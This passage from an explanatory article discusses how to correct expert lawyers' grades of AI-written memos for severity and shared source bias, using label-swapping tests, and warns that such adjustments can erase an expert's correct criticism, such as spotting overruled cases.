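The grades would be exactly the same whether the AI memos are good and every grader is prejudiced (left) or the memos are worse and the panel is fair (right). *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) describes a more elaborate model that infers the consensus among graders after allowing for differences between items, but that consensus is the wrong target if the profession shares a prejudice.

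In the earlier example, a shared penalty of one point would make the lawyer's true source bias 1.8, so an AI memo that got a 5 should get 7.3 instead of 6.3. To measure the shared penalty, the evaluator could have a panel of similar lawyers grade the same AI memos, sometimes labeled as AI-written and sometimes as human-written. If the panel's average is 5.5 with the AI label and 6.5 with the human label, the shared penalty is one point, provided the lawyers believe the labels.

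If swapping labels isn't possible, the evaluator could instead compare the panel's grades for AI and human memos with the same number of confirmed errors. Lower grades for the AI memos would suggest bias, but the memos might also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they advise the client.

### Correct criticism that an adjustment would erase

An adjustment can also remove the most valuable marks in the data. Suppose four lawyers give a set of AI memos 7s, and a fifth gives them 5s because the memos rely on cases that a higher court has overruled. The fifth lawyer agrees with the others about human-written memos. The model would assign this lawyer a source bias of two points and raise the 5s to 7s, even though the 5s were right.

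*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) states that the basic model assumes all judges are competent, even though some are stricter than others. When one grader knows something the others don't, the model can represent that knowledge only as severity or bias. The risk of this misreading is greatest for the experts an evaluator most needs, because they notice faults their colleagues miss.

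Evaluators should therefore correct for severity first, and correct for source bias only when they have separate evidence of it. Before adding two points to the fifth lawyer's marks, they could check whether a higher court did overrule the cases. If it did, the other four lawyers' marks need correcting. If the cases are sound, the evaluators could test the lawyer with swapped labels and remove only the part of the penalty that changes with the label.

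The evaluator should also keep the original grades and written reasons, and publish results with and without the adjustment. A serious fault that another expert has confirmed should stay on the record whatever the model estimates about the person who found it.
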